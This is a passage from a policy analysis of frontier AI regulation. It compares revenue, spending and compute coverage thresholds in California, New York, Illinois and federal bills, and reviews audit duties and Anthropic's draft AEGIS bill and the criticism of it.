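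Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, checked more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, connecting as a French user, and recorded which vendors each one used. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. By the end of the year, both figures had returned to their earlier levels, though concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3% higher.

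These results don't show how much of the change the GDPR caused in the long run. Websites had been adding vendors for years and regulators issued few fines in 2018, and each could explain part of the recovery. Johnson and colleagues also didn't observe prices, so higher concentration may not have meant that websites paid more.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the GDPR took effect until six months after. Google and other vendors all lost business, but Google lost proportionately less and so gained market share. Websites that the GDPR did not legally cover also cut back on vendors, so a company exempt from an AI rule may still be affected by it. But the GDPR also bound many small vendors directly, so this evidence applies better to an AI rule without a revenue threshold than to one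 that exempts start-ups.

Research on profits also suggests that smaller firms fared worse. Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, compared European and American companies from 2014 to 2018. Profit margins at data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts, and small and mid-sized firms did worst. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* reports no significant effect on the profits of large technology companies, while the loss at small ones was twice the sample average.

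The effect on total costs may nevertheless have been small. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the GDPR was equivalent to a 20% increase in the cost of data but raised overall production costs by only 0.1% to 0.5%. A developer could likewise report that a rule had doubled its audit spending when the increase was a tiny part of its budget. Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to exempt firms based on size, as a revenue threshold does.

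### Developers near the threshold

The complaint about start-ups is stronger for a start-up that expects to outgrow its exemption. Kudon argued that as the AI industry grows, $500 million in revenue "is actually not that much money". In the invented example, a developer that crosses this threshold must pay $18 million a year. If it earns a 10% profit before assessments, it makes about $50 million just below the threshold and $32 million just above it. Its revenue has to reach $680 million before it earns $50 million again. Firm B, with $600 million in revenue, would earn more if its revenue were just below the threshold.

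France has had a similar threshold for employers. Firms with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and report in detail on their employment contracts, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number of firms with 49 workers and a sharp drop at 50. About 12% of firms stayed at exactly 49 workers for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

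Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the duties from the whole distribution of firm sizes, comparing the number of firms above the threshold with the number they would expect from the pattern below it. They found that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, combined with a negative fixed cost that reduced the initial jump. A firm hiring its 50th worker faced a new cost of about a fifth of one worker's annual wage, or 0.4% of its payroll, and the cost rose with each further worker. Firms avoided the threshold even though the initial cost of crossing it was fairly small.

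Small firms gained from the French rules. In the model, the duties reduce larger firms' demand for workers, which lowers wages, so small firms, which are exempt, can hire more cheaply. Workers lose the most, followed by large firms. Garicano and colleagues put the overall loss at 3.4% of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, and 1.3% if wages could fall freely. They model the duties as a tax, so these figures don't include benefits such as safer workplaces.

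An AI developer may respond less than a French manufacturer did, because it can't control its revenue as precisely as an employer can control how many people it hires. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would also pass through the awkward range, from $500 million to $680 million, in a little over five months, so it would be foolish to stop growing to avoid the fee. A slower-growing developer has more reason to limit its growth or split its business between companies.

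A drafter can make the jump smaller by phasing in the duty. If the rule required only one assessment from companies just above $500 million, the same developer would earn $50 million again once its revenue reached $560 million. B would then be better off at its present size than below the threshold. But one assessment may not give enough protection, since a company's revenue doesn't determine how dangerous its model is.

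### Large developers with different practices

Suppose Firm E also has $20 billion in revenue, but its staff and outside specialists test its models together year-round. If the rule doesn't count this as an assessment, E must pay $18 million for three separate assessments. That is 0.09% of its revenue, too little to put E out of business, so A can't expect to gain from its departure.

E may still have a good complaint. If it has to stop its continuous testing to free specialists for the three assessments, the rule could make its models less safe. If it must wait for an assessment before each release, the delay could cost far more than the fee and give A time to win E's customers. A reviewer who considers only whether E can afford $18 million would miss both problems. The drafter could fix them by accepting continuous testing that finds the same dangers as the assessments, without lowering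 the standard for A or exempting E.

The three kinds of competitor therefore need different remedies. An exemption helps a start-up but not E, and recognising E's method doesn't help B if B hasn't done any testing. B may need less frequent assessments, more time or a cheaper form of assessment. When a trade association complains on behalf of "smaller developers", the reviewer should ask which of its members are above the threshold and what each would pay.

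### Why a gain for one firm does not show that a rule is bad

In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman treat the dominant firm's profit, the harm to its competitors and the effect on consumers separately. They show that a profitable cost-raising strategy can in some cases lower prices, and that competitors' profits can even rise. These results come from a model and may be uncommon, but they mean we can't infer harm to the public from one firm's gain alone.

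A safety rule also protects people outside the AI market. Someone killed in a bioweapon attack may never have bought an AI subscription, so subscription prices do not measure the value of preventing the attack.

In the two-firm example, three assessments a year cost A and B $24 million in total. Leaving aside any effect on competition, the assessments are worth that cost if they reduce the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than 2.4 percentage points. For a $100 billion disaster, the reduction would only need to exceed 0.024 points. A's profit doesn't affect this calculation, but higher prices or the loss of B as a competitor would count against the rule.

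A drafter can use the same arithmetic to find an unnecessary detail in a good rule. Requiring three assessments instead of two costs the two firms another $12 million a year. To justify that cost by helping prevent a $1 billion disaster, the third assessment must reduce the annual chance of the disaster by a further 1.2 percentage points, however much the first two reduce it. If the third would mostly repeat the first two, the drafter should require only two, even though A already does two.

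Any rule that requires a good practice will favour the firms that adopted the practice early. If legislators rejected every such rule, they could require only practices that no company had yet tried, and developers would have less reason to invest in safety before the law made them. A's gain is a reason to check its evidence that a third assessment is necessary, and B's $18 million cost is a reason to check its evidence that the assessment is unnecessary.

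## Choosing who is covered: compute, revenue and spending

A reviewer needs to know which competitors a duty covers before estimating what it costs each of them. Nearly every coverage threshold for frontier AI starts with training compute, and most add a test of the company's revenue or spending. Two drafts with the same figures can cover different companies if one requires a company to meet every test and the other requires only one, or if one counts a single year and the other counts three.

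### Current and proposed thresholds

The most elaborate American threshold is in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. It developed from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft the two published in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hopes for a committee hearing in November.

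The bill has three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A very large one must also retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to continuously assess whether its precautions are adequate.

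California's SB 53 has a basic tier and a large tier (CounselStack reproduces the definitions). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 define a large frontier developer much as the June draft does. Anthropic reportedly proposed its own threshold in a June 2026 policy framework.

| Text | Training compute (FLOP) | Money test |
|---|---|---|
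| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk; the Commission can designate other models | None |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Large: over $500 million gross revenue in the preceding calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26, at a compute cost over $100 million | Over $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Large: over $500 million annual revenue |
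| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Large: over $500 million annual revenue |
| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Over 10^26 | Basic: over $50 million gross revenue in the prior calendar year. Large: over $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 | Over 10^26 | Basic: none. Large: over $50 million gross revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
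| Anthropic's framework, June 2026, as reported | 10^25 | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending |

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 had no revenue test. It applied to any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. It also counted some distilled models, which a developer trains to imitate a larger model's outputs, if the compute for one cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul changed the type of threshold and brought the act close to SB 53.

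A developer with $150 million in training costs and $100 million in annual revenue would have had the full duties under the first version of the act, but has only the lighter ones under the amended version. The amended act can also cover a company that the first version would not have. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $60 million, a company with $1 billion in revenue could train one frontier model and stay below the old cost threshold while exceeding the new revenue threshold.

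### Four invented developers

Suppose four developers have each trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $150 million, and offer it in Europe and the United States. Their finances differ:

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue in 36 months | AI spending last year | AI spending in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | $0 | $0 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Thrifty developer | $600 million | $600 million | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
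| Heavy spender | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | $15 billion |
| Conglomerate | $100 billion | $300 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion |

The research lab lets people use its model for free, and the thrifty developer made its first sales last year. The conglomerate earns nearly all its money from shops and telephones, and only $100 million a year from AI. The thresholds sort them as follows, if the figures in Anthropic's framework are annual:

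| Text | Research lab | Thrifty developer | Heavy spender | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Basic | Large | Large | Large |
| June federal draft | Not covered | Large | Large | Large |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Basic | Basic | Large | Large |
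| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act bill joins its revenue and spending tests with "and", which keeps two of the four developers out of the large tier. The research lab spends three times the required amount but has no revenue. The thrifty developer has 12 times the required revenue but spends $200 million too little. If the bill said "or", all four would be large. The heavy spender would also become very large, because it spends $15 billion and fails only the revenue test. So would the conglomerate, because of its revenue from shops and telephones, although it spends less than a quarter of the required $10 billion on AI. A drafter who wanted to add the heavy spender to the top tier without the conglomerate could drop that tier's revenue test and keep its spending test.

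Exempting the research lab from the large tier is hard to justify on public-interest grounds. The lab spent $1.5 billion last year, so it can afford an audit. A lab with no customers might expose fewer people to its model, but the bill defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development and storage. Someone could steal the model before the lab sells anything.

SB 1047 went through a similar change. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the May 2024 version covered models above 10^26 operations or models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test, which models had to meet in addition to the compute threshold. The performance test was meant to cover capable models that needed little compute. Requiring the cost test instead was meant to avoid covering cheap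 models that no longer posed an unusual danger.

Counting total revenue places the conglomerate in the same tier as a specialist AI company under SB 53, even though its AI sales are only $100 million. Counting only AI revenue avoids this, but AI revenue is harder to measure. If a company uses a model to choose advertisements, somebody has to decide how much of the advertising revenue came from the model. Specialists such as OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their revenue from AI, while Google and Meta could attribute much of theirs to advertising, so an AI revenue test on its own would tend to favour Google and Meta. The alternative spending test in Anthropic's framework removes most of that advantage, because both companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research.

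The measurement period matters most for growing companies. If the thrifty developer had earned its $600 million evenly over three years, its annual revenue would be $200 million and SB 53 would not treat it as large. The FRONTIER Act bill uses a total for the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. Suppose the heavy spender earned $0.5 billion, $1 billion and $2.5 billion in the last three years and now earns at a rate of $5 billion a year. Each month adds about $417 million to its total and removes about $42 million from three years earlier. After three months the total passes $5 billion, and the company qualifies as very large. A calendar-year test would not classify it that way until the following January.

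### What counts as revenue and spending

The bill does not define "gross revenues". If the research lab had no customers but kept $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would receive $120 million over 36 months. Companies usually list interest like this as other income rather than revenue, but the lab might have to argue with the government about whether it had crossed the $50 million threshold.

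The bill's definition of AI spending includes money spent on security and evaluation. A developer with enough revenue and $980 million in other AI spending would enter the large tier if it paid $25 million for outside safety tests. It could avoid that tier by testing less, much as French firms stopped hiring at 49 workers. A drafter could exclude safety work from the total, but developers would then have a reason to label more of their spending as safety work.

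The definition also covers every kind of AI. If the conglomerate spent $9 billion on self-driving cars, its total would rise to $11.4 billion and it would count as very large, with no change in its work on frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a sample clause that would avoid this by counting only research and development aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

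Like SB 53, the bill counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's own, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving its sales to a sister company. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent company that owns an AI lab directly. A court might not accept that reading, but adding "directly or" before the reference to intermediaries would settle the question.

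### Which real developers are covered

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies above the June draft's $500 million threshold, though this is the outlet's own reading and not an official list. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, earns more than $300 billion a year, and Meta earns more than $150 billion. If Meta has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it is also a large developer under SB 53.

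Moving a revenue threshold from $500 million to $1 billion would therefore not affect Google or Meta. It would matter to smaller developers, so a reviewer should look among them for a company that gains or loses from the change.

The bill's very large tier is harder to apply from public information. Alphabet and Meta easily pass the $5 billion revenue test, but the bill created the category "AI-related development expenditures", which isn't a standard line in company accounts. A company may use the same data centre to train models at night and answer customers' questions during the day, so it has to decide how much of the data centre's cost to count. A drafter should ask each developer to calculate its total under the proposed definition before settling on $10 billion.

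### From the June draft to the July bill

ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes the June draft's two revenue thresholds, $50 million for any frontier developer and $500 million for a large one. In a Frequently Asked Questions document, the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) contrasted the draft with a California law that applies to developers of every size, saying the federal draft would exempt open-source developers, start-ups and organisations with fewer resources from transparency reporting.

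The $50 million floor also exempted well-funded companies that had not begun to sell anything. A LessWrong post, *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever. According to the post, the company had more than $3 billion in funding and no revenue, so it could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations without having to tell anyone. The post did not claim that it had done so.

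The July bill removed the revenue floor from the basic tier. If Safe Superintelligence has trained or begun to train such a model, it would have to report serious safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework unless its revenue also exceeded $50 million in 36 months. The bill dropped the $500 million figure and moved the $50 million figure to the large tier, where it now applies to three years of revenue instead of one, an average of less than $17 million a year. The new $1 billion spending test therefore does more than the revenue test to keep smaller companies out of that tier.

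These changes increased some developers' duties and reduced others'. The research lab went from having no duties to having the basic ones, while the thrifty developer dropped from large to basic. The heavy spender remained large, but its duties also became lighter. The June draft required every large developer to retain an IVO, while the July bill requires this only of very large ones, so the heavy spender now needs an ordinary annual audit instead.

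The public documents do not identify who asked for the new figures. The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) invited comments from stakeholders, experts and the public. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, later thanked the sponsors for accepting improvements "from across the field" but did not link anyone to the thresholds. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill gives the figures but not their source.

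The $1 billion spending figure matches one in Anthropic's reported framework, which is a reason to ask the sponsors for the comments they received. The match is weak evidence that Anthropic supplied the figure, because $1 billion is a round number and Ball and Ramakrishnan had used it in their sample clause a year earlier. The bill also departs from Anthropic's proposal in ways that help smaller competitors. Its compute threshold is ten times higher, and it joins its criteria with "and" rather than Anthropic's "or", which keeps the research lab and the thrifty developer out of the large tier. Both would be covered under Anthropic's proposal.

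### Fine-tuning another company's model

A company can fine-tune another company's open-weight model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In the FRONTIER Act bill, the compute that makes a company a frontier developer includes "the original training run" and any fine-tuning or other substantial modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The bill does not specify whether the original run counts toward the fine-tuning company's compute if another company carried it out.

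Suppose one company publishes a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10^23. If the original compute counts toward the start-up's total, the start-up becomes a frontier developer. If only its own compute counts, it reaches a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold.

The text supports inheritance because it refers to "a preceding foundation model", not the developer's own preceding model. The argument against inheritance is that the start-up itself has not trained anything with more than 10^26 operations. This reading fits the sponsors' stated aims better. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". But a start-up would be taking a risk if it relied on a press statement instead of the text. SB 53 has an almost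 identical clause, so California has the same ambiguity.

A start-up that inherited the compute would have only the basic duties unless it also passed both money tests. It would still have to publish a report when it released its model, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The June draft's $50 million floor would have protected most start-ups from this. The sponsors removed the floor, which extended the bill to well-funded labs with no sales but also made it more important to settle who inherits training compute.

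Inheritance would give some start-ups a reason to switch from open-weight to closed models, because a start-up that only sends questions to a closed model through a paid service doesn't train anything and so would have no developer duties. A company that publishes its models would therefore have a good objection to inheritance.

Counting only a company's own compute leaves a different gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company exceeded 10^26.

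SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A modified version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This would exempt the start-up but would not cover the 1.1 × 10^26 model, because the original model was below the threshold for covered models. A drafter could instead count the original model's compute whenever a company adds at least 10^25 operations of its own. The start-up would then be exempt, and the company that added 2 × 10^25 would be covered. No compute threshold deals well with the removal of a model's safeguards, which may take very little training, so a drafter worried about that should write a separate duty for it.

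### The case for compute thresholds

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) defend compute thresholds in their own names. One of their reasons is that developers' compute totals often differ by a factor of ten or more, so most developers will know which side of the threshold they are on. Another is that compute is strongly correlated with advanced capabilities.

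Arnold and Bernardo conclude that compute, combined with other tests, is currently better than a threshold based on the developer. They would most like to add an evaluation of what a model can do. A rule could use compute to decide which models to evaluate, then apply its stricter duties only to those with dangerous capabilities. They would give small businesses exemptions or lighter duties, which they think is often better than arguing over the compute threshold itself.

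A compute threshold also treats a model the same no matter who owns it. The four invented developers have used the same amount of compute, but the FRONTIER Act bill puts them in two different tiers because of their finances.

### The case for company-based thresholds

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a company's spending the main test. Their illustrative clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable models in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the rule can apply before the company has finished a model. The paper also allows for combined tests, including 10^26 operations together with a spending test.

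They argue that many risks come from how a company works rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. Testing each model separately could also miss the danger of a company using two together, such as one that can act independently and a weaker one that knows how to make a biological weapon.

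They compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as companies because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, which suits medicines better because each takes years to develop and the development process changes little.

A threshold can also be based on a company's users rather than its spending. A separate draft statute by Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly American users, averaged over a year, for one of its sections. That might make sense for duties meant to protect users, but it would miss a lab that has a dangerous model and doesn't release it.

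The most obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the work among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. They reply that the biggest spenders would still need separate regulation, but admit they have no very good answer for companies that spend less. A legislature that expects dangerous capabilities to spread should therefore not rely on a high spending threshold alone.

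### Where compute goes uncounted

Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, because a model can be dangerous without much training compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. This uses computing power at inference, when someone runs the model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a training threshold doesn't count it. They add that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

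Arnold and Bernardo reply that, for any fixed amount of inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. This is a good reason to keep training compute as a first filter, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Developers and customers can give a small model far more inference compute than a large one, and the small model may then outperform the large one while remaining below the threshold.

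Distillation also causes trouble because a smaller model can acquire some of a larger one's abilities with much less training of its own. Arnold and Bernardo think one set of paperwork could often cover such similar models, but rules against a particular harm may have to include the distilled versions.

Outsiders often can't check compute totals either, because developers don't have to publish them. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite Microsoft research suggesting that o1-mini has about 100 billion parameters, but warn that the figure could be wrong. By the usual formula, a model that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 11 times as many as in the earlier 400-billion-parameter example. So o1-mini was probably below the threshold, but only OpenAI could know for certain. To enforce the threshold, a regulator would need access to developers' training records.

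Even with the records, the regulator would need to know what to count. Many developers train models on text written by other models. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training, after having a 400-billion-parameter model write 15 trillion tokens of training text. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing the text takes:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

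The developer is covered if the computing used to create training text counts, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^26, and exempt if it doesn't. The FRONTIER Act bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, but does not mention computing used to create training text. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether failed training runs count, and warn that states might answer such questions differently.

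A drafter can reduce these problems by using a company test to decide who is covered and then carefully choosing which models the duties apply to. The FRONTIER Act bill does only the first. It requires a large developer's safety framework to cover "each frontier model", so a distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train falls outside it, even if the model is nearly as capable as the larger one and the same company trained both. Requiring the framework to cover any model that could cause the specified harm would close that gap without covering more companies.

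## Writing duties that more than one developer can meet

Drafters of frontier AI rules have mostly based the duties of covered companies on what leading developers already did voluntarily. These duties are workable because at least one company has tried them, but they may include habits of that company that others don't need to copy.

### How company practice becomes law

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. Several developers published one before any American law required it. In June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal standard that would make developers of powerful models adopt and disclose such policies. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wrote that Anthropic already released this information and that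 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. He thought a law might still be necessary because companies could have less reason to be open as their models became more powerful.

California's SB 53 turned the practice into a duty later that year. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the version of the bill that Anthropic endorsed required large developers to publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core priorities in New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

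Practices also spread between companies before any legislature acts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but if it is even partly right, a practice that began at Anthropic may be common by the time a drafter copies it, so a reviewer should compare a draft with what every developer does now.

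Very different developers can meet a duty to write a framework and follow it, because each chooses its own methods. But the duty can also reward a company for promising little. A developer that promises ten tests before each release and runs nine breaks the law, while one that promises two and runs both complies.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined developer to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. California can enforce only the SB 53 framework, which isn't necessarily the weaker of the two. A drafter can limit the problem by listing the dangers that every framework must address and letting developers choose the tests.

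### The Illinois audits

SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by having outsiders check whether a company follows its framework. The Illinois Senate passed it 52 to 5, after OpenAI and Anthropic had testified in support. According to Mowshowitz, the major developers were already testing their models before release by late 2026, and it would have been insane not to use third-party testers too. But a tester tries to find out what a model can do, while an auditor may have to read a company's internal records to see whether it ran the tests it had promised.

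Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network objected to the cost for start-ups, but the bill's revenue threshold largely addresses that. He also told Shaw Local that the audits broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework in the first year of such laws. This complaint has some force, because companies supported the state bills partly to get a common national standard. However, Illinois left the shared part mostly intact, so a developer can write one framework for all three states and hire an auditor to meet Illinois's additional requirement.

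TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Senators then amended the bill to specify who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect confidential information, but TechNet repeated its objection in committee that week.

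TechNet's objection is much stronger when an auditor has to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough than when the auditor only has to check whether the company did what it said it would do. More detailed audit rules would reduce the subjectivity, but each added detail could also be modeled on one company's existing reviews. Anthropic was among those who recommended or requested the amendments, along with the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and a nonprofit called Secure AI. A reviewer would want to know who asked for which change, because the amendments' postponement of the deadline from 2027 to 2028 helps every covered company, while a definition of an acceptable audit could help only one.

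Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab thought the bill's requirements were modest and worried that legislators might leave them in place as the long-term norm.

### Replacing a method with a result

The usual advice for a duty that fits one company too closely is to state the result and drop the method. This has a price, which an invented design requirement can show:

> A frontier developer shall have a separate AI model screen every request for help with biological weapons, and an employee shall review each flagged request within 24 hours.

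Developer A already does this. Developer B removes the relevant research from its training data and trains its model to refuse. Suppose biologists get no further with B's model than with A's. B still breaks the law, so a drafter might replace the clause with this one:

> A frontier developer shall take reasonable steps to prevent its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Both developers can now comply, but so can almost anyone else, because each company initially decides which steps are reasonable. Under the original clause, an inspector could find a request in A's logs that nobody had reviewed for three days. Now the inspector has to argue with the company's experts about whether its safeguards were adequate, perhaps after something has gone wrong.

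The drafter can recover some of the lost certainty by making the result measurable:

> A trained biologist who spends a day trying to obtain usable instructions for a biological weapon from the model shall succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts.

This clause is a true performance requirement, and checking it takes a lot of work. A model with a real success rate of exactly 1% would have a 0.99^n chance of showing no successes in n independent attempts. With 100 attempts that chance is 37%, so a model that just fails the standard would often appear to meet it. The chance drops below 5% only at 299 attempts, or 299 days of a biologist's time for each model. Relaxing the limit to 10% would reduce this to 29 attempts, but at a 10% success rate, somebody who tried on ten separate days would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

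The result also depends on who makes the attempt. A developer that chooses its own biologists could choose inexperienced ones, and would then again be judging its own compliance. A measurable result therefore also needs an independent evaluator or an agreed test.

As a compromise, the law can accept A's screening as one way of complying and let any other developer prove that its own method achieves the same result. The rule stays easy for inspectors to enforce against A and doesn't force B to copy A. However, B has to pay for 299 days of testing and A doesn't. If A's screening has never been through the same test, the drafter should require it to pass once before the law accepts it.

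### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico reported on a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers. Anthropic says the bill puts the Advanced AI Framework it published in June into legislative language. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

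The draft bill would require the developers it covers to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. They would also need outside evaluations. A spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* said they would also have to maintain a "robust security programme".

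These duties resemble Anthropic's own practice, but they also resemble SB 53 and the practice of its largest competitors. Most of the criticism concerned the government's power to halt a model. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft, the government could do this only if:

- the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage;
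- the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls; and
- the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington to order the halt.

No other federal agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

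The draft would also displace state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The limit on suspensions has practical consequences because, according to Mowshowitz, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

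Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that passing the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He objected that it requires a judge to weigh the harm of halting a model but not the harm of leaving it running. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of putting its business interests and its fear of the government ahead of safety. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, thought the draft fell short of Anthropic's own framework, which said that Congress should not displace state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

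Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted at length. He said the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. He also said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported this commitment.

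Cimino also said that the power to ask a court for an order would not replace the government's other national security authorities. This seems to conflict with a clause barring every other agency from suspending a model, so the revised text should specify which authorities would remain in force.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI took a position between these two. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other developers had. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act bill, mainly in the power to write detailed rules and the emergency power to shut a model down. He wrote that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit both powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Some parts of the draft are stronger than in the earlier bill. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical, praises its provisions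 on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

### What a harm trigger does

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken its draft's harm trigger directly from California law. The figures do match, but SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for and assess, not to give the state a power to halt models. Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may act. It also requires an imminent risk, where SB 53 requires a "material" one.

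The change matters because setting a trigger too high has different consequences in the two cases. If the trigger for a planning duty is too high, developers write shorter documents, and they may plan for smaller disasters anyway. But the government cannot stop a danger it has already identified if the trigger for halting a model is too high.

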